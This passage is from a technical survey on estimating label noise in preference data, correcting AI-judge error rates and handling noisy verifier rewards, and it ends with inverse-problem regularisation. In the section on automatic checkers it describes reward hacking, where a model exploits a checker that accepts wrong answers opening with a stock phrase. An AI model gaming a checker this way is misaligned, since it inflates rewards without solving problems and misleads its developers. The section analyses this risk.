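Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to the Anthropic HH data without adding flips, and estimated a flip rate of about 25%. They used γ = 2, which had given an estimate of 24% on the film reviews when the true rate was 40%. If the method behaves the same way on HH, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. It could also be lower than 25%, because human raters often disagree for legitimate reasons and the formula counts part of that disagreement as noise.

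Several other estimates exist for this dataset.

| Source | What it measures | Share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu | Wu's own estimate of wrong labels | 10–15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels that the average of ten reward models contradicts | About 25% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Labels that at most three of eight reward models support | 25.8% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | 1 − ξ after robust training | About 25% |
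| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Labels that Cleanlab flags | 39.0% |

All three figures near 25% essentially measure how often a label is implausible according to trained models, so they don't independently confirm the flip rate. Genuine minority preferences and errors that the models share can inflate each figure. The relabelling by Yeh and colleagues also suggests that many of the implausible labels aren't plain mistakes.

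Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Its 39% figure is a share of 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, so it seems to count each response as a separate item with its own label. This could explain why the figure is so high. A good response that loses to a better one gets a negative label, but a classifier given only that response may predict a positive one, and Cleanlab would then flag the label.

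Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the labels that their method would remove and found that many were for harmful requests that a model should refuse. Often both responses gave the user information anyway, and the rankings were inconsistent. These labels resemble the forced choices between two bad responses that Yeh and colleagues describe. They are poor training data, but calling them flipped assumes that one response was clearly better.

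Removing the flagged labels improved the win rate of every training method tested. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. So the filter is useful, but the improvement doesn't confirm that 25% of the labels were wrong, because removing ambiguous labels could also help.

### Re-estimating the flip rate on held-out data

An alternative is to include ε in the preference model and fit it together with the scores. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, did this with a technique from *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026). Their raters were researchers who looked at the electronic structures of two crystals and chose the one with the flatter energy band. Chatbot feedback poses the same statistical problem. The training set had 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons,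 most of which had a single vote.

Okabe and colleagues divided the comparisons into five parts and fitted a reward model and a flip rate jointly on four of them. They discarded this flip rate because the reward model fits its training comparisons almost perfectly, so few labels contradict it. They then froze the reward model and used comparisons it hadn't seen to estimate the flip rate and the scale of the preferences together. The final estimate averages over the plausible scales, so it accounts for the trade-off between flips and weak preferences. It also uses a prior on the flip rate with a mean of 10%.

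Using held-out comparisons makes a large difference to the estimate. In one test, which used a cruder margin, the estimated flip rate was 6.8% on the training comparisons and 30.4% on held-out ones. The higher figure isn't necessarily correct, because the reward model also makes mistakes on new pairs, and some of these look like flipped labels.

Okabe and colleagues tested the method on 2,714 comparisons whose labels came from a computed score. They flipped a known share of the labels, then estimated the flip rate with both their own margin and the cruder one. Developers of diffusion models, which generate images or, in this study, crystals, use the cruder margin as an approximation when they can't compute the probability of a finished output.

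| Labels flipped | Estimate with their margin | Estimate with the cruder margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

Their margin gave decent estimates, although the estimate at 20% was almost eight points too high. The cruder margin added about 20 points to every estimate, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true rate. DPO for language models doesn't need this approximation, but its margins can be wrong for other reasons, and those errors could also inflate the estimated flip rate.

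The estimate doesn't always count the reward model's ordering mistakes as flips. In another test, the reward model learned from pairs ranked by a computed vibration frequency. It misordered 5.4% of the held-out pairs, but the estimated flip rate was only 0.9%. The misordered pairs were probably nearly tied, and such pairs provide little information about ε.

Finding the individual flips was harder than estimating their number, as the detection limit would suggest. Okabe and colleagues ranked the labels by their probability of being flipped, then checked as many from the top as the estimated flip rate implied. Only about a third of those labels were real flips when the true rate was 5% or 10%, and 38% were when it was 20%.

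The estimated flip rate for the experts' votes was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the fitted reward model, so the real uncertainty is larger. The votes disagreed with a numerical score for band flatness 21% of the time. Okabe and colleagues argue that a 5% flip rate can't explain so much disagreement, and that the experts were applying a shared criterion that the score doesn't capture.

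The 5% doesn't include errors that all the experts share, because a flip here is a label that differs from the preferences the reward model learned from the experts.

### Noise-transition matrices

When the two kinds of error have different rates, a single ε can't describe both, so researchers use a noise-transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. For thumbs up and thumbs down, with the error rates μ and ν from the first section, the matrix looks like this.

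| | Recorded as good | Recorded as bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly good | 1 − μ | μ |
| Truly bad | ν | 1 − ν |

A developer who knows the matrix can correct the training loss, for instance by converting the model's predictions for the true labels into predictions for the recorded ones. A later section covers such losses. Developers without trusted labels often estimate μ by finding responses that a model gives a very high probability of being good and calculating the fraction labeled negative. They can estimate ν as the fraction labeled positive among responses that the model gives a very high probability of being bad.

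This makes the estimate depend on a few extreme cases. Suppose μ is 5% and ν is 30%, but only 95% of the responses that look certain to be good are good. About 8% of these responses then have a negative label, so the developer overestimates μ by more than half. If the model was trained on those labels, it may have memorised the wrong ones, which tends to push the estimate down instead.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that such matrices are hard to estimate and that most methods apply the same rates to every item. In its experiments, using them still worked better than ignoring the noise. The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and trained small reward models on top of a fixed language model. On one dataset, HelpSteer, a reward model without correction explained 8.7% of the variation in the clean test labels. Correcting with one matrix for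 all items raised this to 11.6%, and a method that lets the noise vary between items reached 22.2%.

The paper's own method, SelectiveRM, reached 30.8% without estimating a matrix. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses and excludes the labels that fit worst. This works if wrong labels stand out from those of similar responses, but the researchers acknowledge that it may fail when errors are systematic. The developer also has to choose what share of the data to keep. The best share was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the developer still needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong.

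## Estimating noise with a small trusted sample

A small trusted sample lets a developer measure a judge's errors directly, including errors that all judges share, which agreement rates can't reveal. Suppose experts carefully label 100 good and 100 bad responses, and an AI judge rates the same 200. If it accepts 90 of the good responses and rejects 80 of the bad ones, its estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and its estimated specificity is 0.8. The judge can then rate thousands of other responses, and the developer can correct the overall result for these error rates.

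### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Written with sensitivity and specificity, the first section's formula for the share of positive labels is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges.

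Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 accepts 70% of a model's responses. If its specificity is 0.8, the true rate is 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. If its specificity is 0.6, the true rate is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. In the second case, 60 of every 100 responses are good, and the judge accepts 54 of them along with 16 of the 40 bad ones.

A judge's uncorrected scores make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 67% for the judge with a specificity of 0.8, and at 80% for the other judge. Gaps between models also shrink, because the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the denominator of the formula. With a denominator of 0.5, a ten-point improvement looks like five points.

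Statisticians call this denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad responses equally often, in which case the correction is impossible.

### How the uncertainty grows

Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited sample, and dividing by a small J magnifies any error in them. If the judge rates n responses and the experts check m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

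[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the observed rate. More ratings by the judge reduce only the first term. The table assumes an unlimited number of them, 100 checked responses of each kind, an observed rate of 70% and a sensitivity of 0.9.

| Specificity | J | Corrected rate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 71% | ±7 points |
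| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | ±10 points |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 33% | ±22 points |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 20% | ±30 points |

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 checked responses are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) accepted 50% of the responses, the same width would take about 880 checked responses by the formula.

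Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. They estimated the win rates of six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the trusted sample. The correction removed most of the judge's bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in at least 95% of the trials for every model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

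A developer could also ignore the judge and average the experts' labels. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction is more precise than this average only if both are above about 0.85. At 0.9, it is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena were accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

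### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the experts' labels only to learn about the judge. But when the experts label a random sample of the responses under evaluation, the share they approve is already an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that estimate and uses the judge to improve it. The version called PPI++ computes

experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the sample).

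Suppose the experts approve 58% of a sample, and the judge accepts 66% of that sample and 70% of the remaining responses. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate should be somewhat above 58%. With λ = 0.57, it is 58 + 0.57 × (70 − 66) = 60.3%. The original PPI sets λ to 1, while PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, the best λ is 0, and the estimate is just the experts' rate.

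The next table compares the methods for a true rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.6 and 200 randomly chosen expert labels, again with unlimited ratings by the judge.

| Method | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.7 points |
| Experts' labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

With this judge, PPI++ makes 200 expert labels about as informative as 280. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same 200 labels would be about as informative as 1,000, so the benefit depends heavily on the judge.

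Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges did poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is so wide that it gives very little information about a win rate.

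In this experiment, the judges seem to have added little or nothing to the PPI++ result. By the usual formula, the roughly 41 to 49 human votes in the trusted samples would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide on their own.

### Limits on the judge's error

Sometimes a developer knows only a range for the judge's error rates. If sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the observed rate is 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 77%. Having the judge rate more responses would not narrow this range.

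*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to stabilise an estimate from few expert labels. The method looks for the three values that together best explain all the data: the failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches, and the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The judge's two rates must stay within ranges computed from the trusted sample. For instance, if the judge caught 16 of 20 failures in that sample, the share it catches would have to lie between roughly 67% and 87%.

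These ranges are deliberately narrow 75% credible intervals, so each should miss the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias because the estimate varies less from sample to sample. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% below that of the alternatives, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more expert labels. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when expert labels were scarce.

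### Using one model's calibration for another

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which is that it stays accurate when the share of good responses changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Suppose a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.6, half the responses in the trusted sample are good, and 80% of a new model's responses are good. The judge accepts 65% of the trusted sample, so it appears to overstate quality by 15 points. It accepts 80% of the new responses, which happens to be correct. PPI with λ = 1 would subtract the 15 points and report 65%, while Rogan-Gladen would report 80%.

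When a judge is calibrated once and its error rates are reused for every later model, the correction works only if the judge is equally good at judging each model's responses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. Fiedler could check their verdicts against the answer key.

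On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. One of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The table shows the gap each method estimated from Mistral Large's verdicts.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
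| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing a calibration made the error much worse. When two models share one, the corrected gap is simply the observed gap divided by J. The correction can therefore enlarge a gap but never reverse it, so any advantage that the judge wrongly gives one model grows too. Fiedler shows that if the calibration comes from model B, the error in model A's corrected rate is

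[θ × (sens_A − sens_B) − (1 − θ) × (spec_A − spec_B)] / J_B,

where θ is model A's true rate. For Gemma this predicts an error of about −46 points. The actual estimate was 24.4%, which is 52 points too low.

PPI++ found the right winner but overstated the gap, and its interval did not contain the true value. It relies mostly on the checked labels when the judge is poor, so an unlucky choice of calibration questions may explain the error. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted exactly 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct responses, which suggests that the rejections had more to do with the responses themselves, perhaps because they left out steps, than with a quirk of one judge.

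Fiedler recommends calibrating on both models first and comparing the two values of J. In biology, the values differed clearly (0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). In mathematics, the difference could have been chance, yet a shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. A developer therefore needs some labels for each new model, so sharing a calibration saves much less labeling.

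### Automatic checkers in training

The same error rates matter when developers use a checker's verdicts as rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the checker by two rates. The false positive rate ρ0 is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate ρ1 is the chance that it rejects a correct one. The corrected reward is

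(r − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single answer. If ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer gets 0 on average. The corrected rewards are right on average, but they become very large when ρ0 + ρ1 is close to 1.

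Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only ρ1. Training multiplies each update by ρ1 if the checker accepted the answer and by ρ1 − 1 if it rejected it. With the same rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers have an average weight of −0.7. Training makes wrong answers less likely, so correct ones become more likely.

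The forward weights equal the uncorrected reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ1, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of this kind of training. Under Cai and colleagues' assumptions, the uncorrected update, which they call biased, is therefore wrong only in size. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, it is 70% as large as it would be with a perfect checker. Training then takes roughly twice as many sampled answers to get an equally clear direction, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has relatively more influence. So if errors are equally likely on all wrong answers, and equally likely on all correct answers, they mainly slow learning as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1.

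The popular training method GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. This standardisation cancels the correction completely, because the correction only shifts and stretches the original rewards. Cai and colleagues noticed this and insert their corrected weights after that step, so any gain over ordinary GRPO may come partly from skipping the standardisation. Standardisation can make rare mistakes count heavily. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets a weight of 3.9, whereas with a perfect checker the group would have no effect.

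Cai and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that both corrections did better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training with error-free rewards. They also report that the forward version was more stable under heavy noise.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Cai and colleagues cite work in which some AI checkers accepted 35 to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step". Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones and 50% of wrong ones that begin this way. A model that solves 30% of the problems would raise its average reward from 0.34 to 0.65 by adding the phrase. Without the phrase, it would have to solve 63% of them to get the same reward. A correction with one ρ0 for all answers can't remove this incentive, since it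 treats every accepted answer alike. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections still helped when error rates varied between answers, but that doesn't guarantee protection against a loophole the model can learn to exploit.

### Estimating false negatives during training

Error rates can change during training because the model's answers change, so Cai and colleagues re-estimate ρ1 as training proceeds, using a procedure they call appeals. This procedure suits rule-based checkers, which often reject correct answers in an unexpected format but rarely accept wrong ones.

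1. The rule-based checker accepts or rejects each answer.
2. A small language model re-examines a random share of the rejected answers.
3. The number that it accepts, divided by the share re-examined, estimates how many correct answers the checker rejected.
4. Dividing this estimate by the total number of correct answers, accepted and rejected, gives ρ1.
5. Averaging over recent training steps smooths the result.

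Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. The second model re-examines 60 of the rejected answers and accepts 15. At that rate, about 150 of the 600 rejected answers are correct, so the estimated ρ1 is 150 / (400 + 150), or 27%.

The small language model is the trusted standard here, so its mistakes distort the estimate. If it also accepted 5% of the wrong answers, the estimate would rise to about 30%.

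ρ1, the share of correct answers that are rejected, is also easy to confuse with the share of rejected answers that are correct. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct, and give it as an example of a false negative rate. Suppose the checker judged 1,000 answers and every answer it accepted was correct. If it rejected 600, 38% would mean a ρ1 of about 36%. If it rejected only 200, ρ1 would be about 9%.

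### CleanRM

CleanRM, a three-stage training method from Pan and colleagues, uses a few clean ratings to estimate two separate error rates for each response. μ is the chance that the response gets a negative label if it is good, and ν is the chance that it gets a positive label if it is bad.

1. A small neural network predicts μ and ν from the response, and the method converts the recorded label r into an estimate of the true one, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
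2. The method compares these estimates with the clean ratings and adjusts the network until the two sets match as closely as possible.
3. A reward model learns from the noisy labels with a loss that uses the predicted μ and ν to cancel the errors on average.

The comparison in stage 2 uses optimal transport, which matches the items in one collection to those in another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The difference is small if two responses are similar in meaning and their labels agree. Clean ratings can therefore help estimate the error rates of similar responses that no expert has checked.

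Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between responses. On HelpSteer, CleanRM explained 34.3% of the variation in the clean test labels. The best competing method that used the clean training labels explained 29.1%, and the best that didn't use them explained 28.6%. A reward model trained without any correction did worse than always predicting the average. When CleanRM used one error rate for all responses, it explained only 10.0%, so most of its advantage came from letting the rates vary.

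The better reward model also improved later training. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on a safety benchmark after training with CleanRM's rewards, compared with 0.749 with the best alternative and 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model.

This is good evidence that a few clean ratings help, though the test favoured the method. Pan and colleagues generated the noise from another reward model's predictions, so the error rates depended on features that a neural network can learn from the responses. Real raters may also err for reasons that can't be learned from the text, such as fatigue. Also, the main results measure the reward model's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence that the estimated error rates are right. The method handles ratings of single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between two responses to future work.

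### When the trusted sample is wrong

All these methods treat the trusted labels as the truth. If experts wrongly reject 5% of good responses and wrongly approve 5% of bad ones, they will approve 86% of a model's responses when 90% are good. PPI's estimate would then converge on 86%, and having the experts check more responses would not correct the error.

Errors in the trusted labels also make a good judge look less accurate than it is. If experts err on 10% of items and the judge errs independently on 3%, they will disagree on 12.4% of items, and the calibration will count all of those disagreements as the judge's errors. But if the judge and the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

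Benchmarks have the same problem when their answer keys contain errors, and it gets worse as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 problems, and no model gives any of those wrong answers. A model that solves half the problems appears to fail 525, but only 25 of those are correct answers marked wrong. A model that solves 98% scores only 93.1%, because 49 of its 69 apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong.

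Expert verdicts can be much less reliable than this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same 10% or so of submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they agreed on 75% of them, which gives a κ of only 0.33. An AI reviewer calibrated on one committee's decisions would inherit much of that randomness.

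Kim and colleagues used a more specific standard. They split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms, and 45 scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence supported it. Of the criticisms from an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2, 60.0% met all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. If the human reviews had served as the answer key, some of the AI reviewer's valid criticisms would have counted as errors. The scientists' ratings can be wrong too, but a rating of one criticism is easier to check than a verdict on a whole paper.

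A developer can look for errors in a trusted sample by having a second expert label part of it independently. Reviewing only the items on which the judge and the first expert disagree takes less work, but it misses the errors they share. It also tends to overstate the judge's accuracy, because each correction in the judge's favour raises its measured accuracy while the shared errors still count as correct. The second expert should therefore also check a random selection of the items on which the judge and the first expert agree.

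## What regularisation theory says about an unknown noise level

The methods for estimating noise described so far all need an assumption, such as independent raters or correct expert labels. Mathematicians who reconstruct images from scanner data have a similar problem, and one of them proved a theorem about it in the 1980s. According to the theorem, if small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer, no method that uses only the noisy data will approach the right answer for every possible pattern of errors as those errors shrink. The theorem applies under narrower conditions than this summary suggests, and researchers have found several ways around it.

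### Inverse problems

An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from its observed effects. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, give the example of X-ray tomography, where a scanner measures how much the rays weaken along many lines through the body and a computer reconstructs the density at each point. Another of their examples is inferring the earlier temperatures along a metal rod from later measurements. Because heat spreads, very different starting temperatures can lead to almost the same later ones, so a small measurement error can change the answer a lot.

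Write x for the unknown object, A for the known process and y = Ax for the exact data. The measured data differ from y by at most δ, the noise level. (Distances here are the square root of the sum of squared differences.)

Suppose x has three components, and A multiplies them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the true x is (1, 1, 0), the exact data are (1, 0.1, 0). If each measurement is 0.01 too high, the measured data are (1.01, 0.11, 0.01) and δ is 0.01 × √3, or about 0.017. Dividing by the three factors gives (1.01, 1.1, 1), so the same measurement error of 0.01 leads to errors of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in the components of x.

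In many physical problems the factors get ever closer to zero, so the amplification has no limit. The inverse of A is then discontinuous, so arbitrarily small changes in the data can correspond to large changes in x. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed.

### Too little and too much regularisation

Tikhonov regularisation looks for an x that fits the data reasonably well without being large. It minimises

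‖Ax − data‖² + α‖x‖²,

where α sets the strength of the regularisation. For a component with factor s and measured value d, the solution is s·d / (s² + α). At α = 0 this is plain division by s. A larger α hardly affects components with large factors but pulls those with small factors towards zero. The table shows the results for the example. The residual is the distance between the measured data and the data that the solution would produce.

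| α | Solution | Error in the solution | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1.01, 1.10, 1.00) | 1.01 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | (1.01, 1.09, 0.50) | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | (1.01, 1.00, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.55, 0.01) | 0.45 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0.10, 0.00) | 0.90 | 0.136 |

With too little regularisation, the third component is mostly amplified noise, while too much removes most of the second component's real value. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Clason, 2021) splits the total error into a data error and an approximation error. The data error is at most δ times the largest amplification the method allows, which is 1/(2√α) for Tikhonov regularisation, so this bound grows as α falls. The approximation error is the error that would remain with exact data, and it shrinks as α falls.

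Regularisation did well here because the true third component was zero. If it had been 1, the solution at α = 0.001 would have given 0.18. Where the data can't determine x, the method assumes that x contains little of whatever A suppresses most. Clason proves that in ill-posed problems even a known δ gives no error bound that holds for every x of the same size. Such a bound requires a source condition, which makes the assumption about x precise. The best possible worst-case error then shrinks in proportion to δ^(ν/(ν+1)), where a larger ν means a stronger assumption. For ν = 1, reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces this error only tenfold.

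### The discrepancy principle

If δ is known, there is a simple way to choose α. Even the true x doesn't fit the measured data exactly, and its residual can be as large as δ. A solution with a much smaller residual is therefore fitting noise. The discrepancy principle, due to Morozov, selects the largest α for which

residual ≤ τδ,

where τ is a number slightly above 1. In practice, one tries smaller and smaller values of α and stops at the first that meets the condition. With τ = 1.1, the limit in the example is 0.019, so the search stops at α = 0.001, the best value in the table.

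A wrong δ can lead to a wrong α. If the assumed δ is half the true value, the limit is 0.0095, the search continues to α = 0.0001, and the error rises from 0.09 to 0.51. At a tenth of the true δ, the search continues to α = 0.00001, with an error of 0.91. Assuming twice the true δ makes no difference here because the steps between the values of α are coarse. At five times the true δ, the search stops at α = 0.01, with an error of 0.45, and at ten times it stops at α = 0.1, with an error of 0.90.

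Guessing the noise level too high is generally safer than guessing it too low, although the two mistakes look about equally bad in this example. Too much regularisation shrinks the solution towards zero, so the error it causes can't be larger than x itself, which has a size of 1.41 here. The error from too little regularisation has no such limit. A fourth component with a factor of 0.001 and the same measurement error of 0.01 would add an error of 10.

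### The Bakushinskii veto

Often δ is unknown. A rule that computes α from the measured data alone is called heuristic. Bakushinskii's theorem, known as the veto, states that a heuristic rule can guarantee worst-case convergence for every true x only if the inverse of A is continuous. Worst-case convergence means that as δ goes to zero, the largest error that any measurement within δ of the exact data could cause also goes to zero.

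The proof is short. Suppose that such a rule exists, and write R(data) for the solution it gives.

1. Take exact data y that come from some x. They are a possible measurement at every noise level, because an error of zero is always within δ. The rule doesn't use δ, so R(y) stays the same as δ shrinks. Convergence then requires R(y) = x, so the rule must invert exact data perfectly.
2. Take other objects x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, whose exact data y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on come closer and closer to y. By step 1, R(yₙ) = xₙ for each of them.
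3. Each yₙ is also a possible noisy measurement of y, with an error equal to the distance between yₙ and y. This error goes to zero, so convergence requires R(yₙ) to approach x.
4. By steps 2 and 3, xₙ approaches x whenever yₙ approaches y. This is what it means for the inverse to be continuous.

Suppose the factors in the example continue as 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, and the measured data are zero except for a value of one millionth in the seventh position, where the factor is also one millionth. If the data are exact, x has a 1 in that position. If the measurement has an error of one millionth, x may be zero. A heuristic rule has to give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least one half. The same problem arises at every later position, with smaller and smaller measurement errors. Someone who knew that δ was a billionth would choose 1, while someone who knew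 it was a millionth could reasonably choose zero.

### What the veto doesn't rule out

With only three components, the inverse is continuous, so the veto doesn't apply. Plain division converges because its error is at most 100δ. This guarantee is weak, since δ must be below 0.001 to ensure an error below 0.1. Clason notes that heuristic rules are possible for finite-dimensional problems but necessarily depend on the number of dimensions.

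The other limitation is that step 3 of the proof needs a noisy measurement that is also the exact data of some other object, and random errors hardly ever produce one. Physical processes such as heat flow smooth things out, so exact data are smooth, whereas random errors make data jagged. Clason reports that many popular heuristic rules converge if one excludes the measurements that cause this problem.

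Three of these rules work as follows.

- **Quasi-optimality** tries a decreasing series of values and selects the α at which moving to the next value changes the solution least.
- **The L-curve criterion** selects the α that minimises the size of the solution times the residual. On a logarithmic plot of one against the other, the curve often looks like an L, and this α lies near its corner.
- **The Hanke-Raus rule** selects the α that minimises the residual divided by √α.

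All three rules fail in the example with three components. When the values of α tried go down to 0.000001, each rule selects one of the two smallest, and the error in the solution is above 0.9. Three unknowns can match three measurements perfectly, so the residual can be small even when the solution is fitting noise. Heuristic rules need many measurements that are almost entirely noise, because these indirectly show how large the noise is.

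Cross-validation selects the regularisation parameter α whose solution best predicts measurements left out of the fit, much as developers tune an assumed flip rate on held-out labels. This requires the errors in the fitted and left-out measurements to be unrelated. If both contain the same systematic error, a solution that reproduces the error predicts the left-out measurements better, so cross-validation can select it.

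### When the noise is random

Becker (2018), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, proves that the veto still applies to random noise if the noise may follow any distribution with an average of zero and limited variance. In that case, no data-only method converges for an ill-posed problem. But if the type of distribution is known, a convergent data-only method can exist even though δ is unknown. Becker constructs one for Gaussian white noise, where the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same typical size in every component.

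The construction first estimates δ from the differences between neighbouring data points. If the exact data change smoothly, two neighbours have nearly the same exact value, and most of the difference between them is noise. Half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance, just as it does for two ratings of the same response. The estimate is wrong if the exact data jump from point to point.

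*Noise Level Free Regularisation of General Linear Inverse Problems* (Jahn, 2022) extends this to white noise that needn't be Gaussian. The method keeps only the first components of the solution and chooses how many from the data. It uses some of the measured components only to make this choice, and these never enter the solution. Jahn proves that the probability of an error above any fixed size goes to zero as the noise level δ goes to zero.

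This result still allows the average squared error to grow without limit as δ falls. In Jahn's counterexample, the true x is zero and each component of the noise is bounded, yet the average squared error is at least 1/(4δ). Bad runs become rarer as δ falls, but their errors grow fast enough to raise the average. To reach the best possible accuracy, the method also needs the components of x to decline in a regular way, so that the ones it can measure give some indication of the ones it can't. Jahn describes a similar limitation in an earlier result by Bauer and Reiß, who showed that quasi-optimality performs optimally under Gaussian white noise, but only in a rather specific setting.

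### Repeated measurement

Repeating the measurement is another way around the veto. Engineers routinely average repeated measurements to reduce noise, and astronomers averaged up to a billion samples for the first image of a black hole. *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto* (Harrach, Jahn and Potthast, 2018) also uses the repeats to estimate the noise level. It divides the spread of the n measurements by √n, so a spread of 0.17 among 100 measurements gives an estimated δ of 0.017. The discrepancy principle then uses this estimate in place of the true δ.

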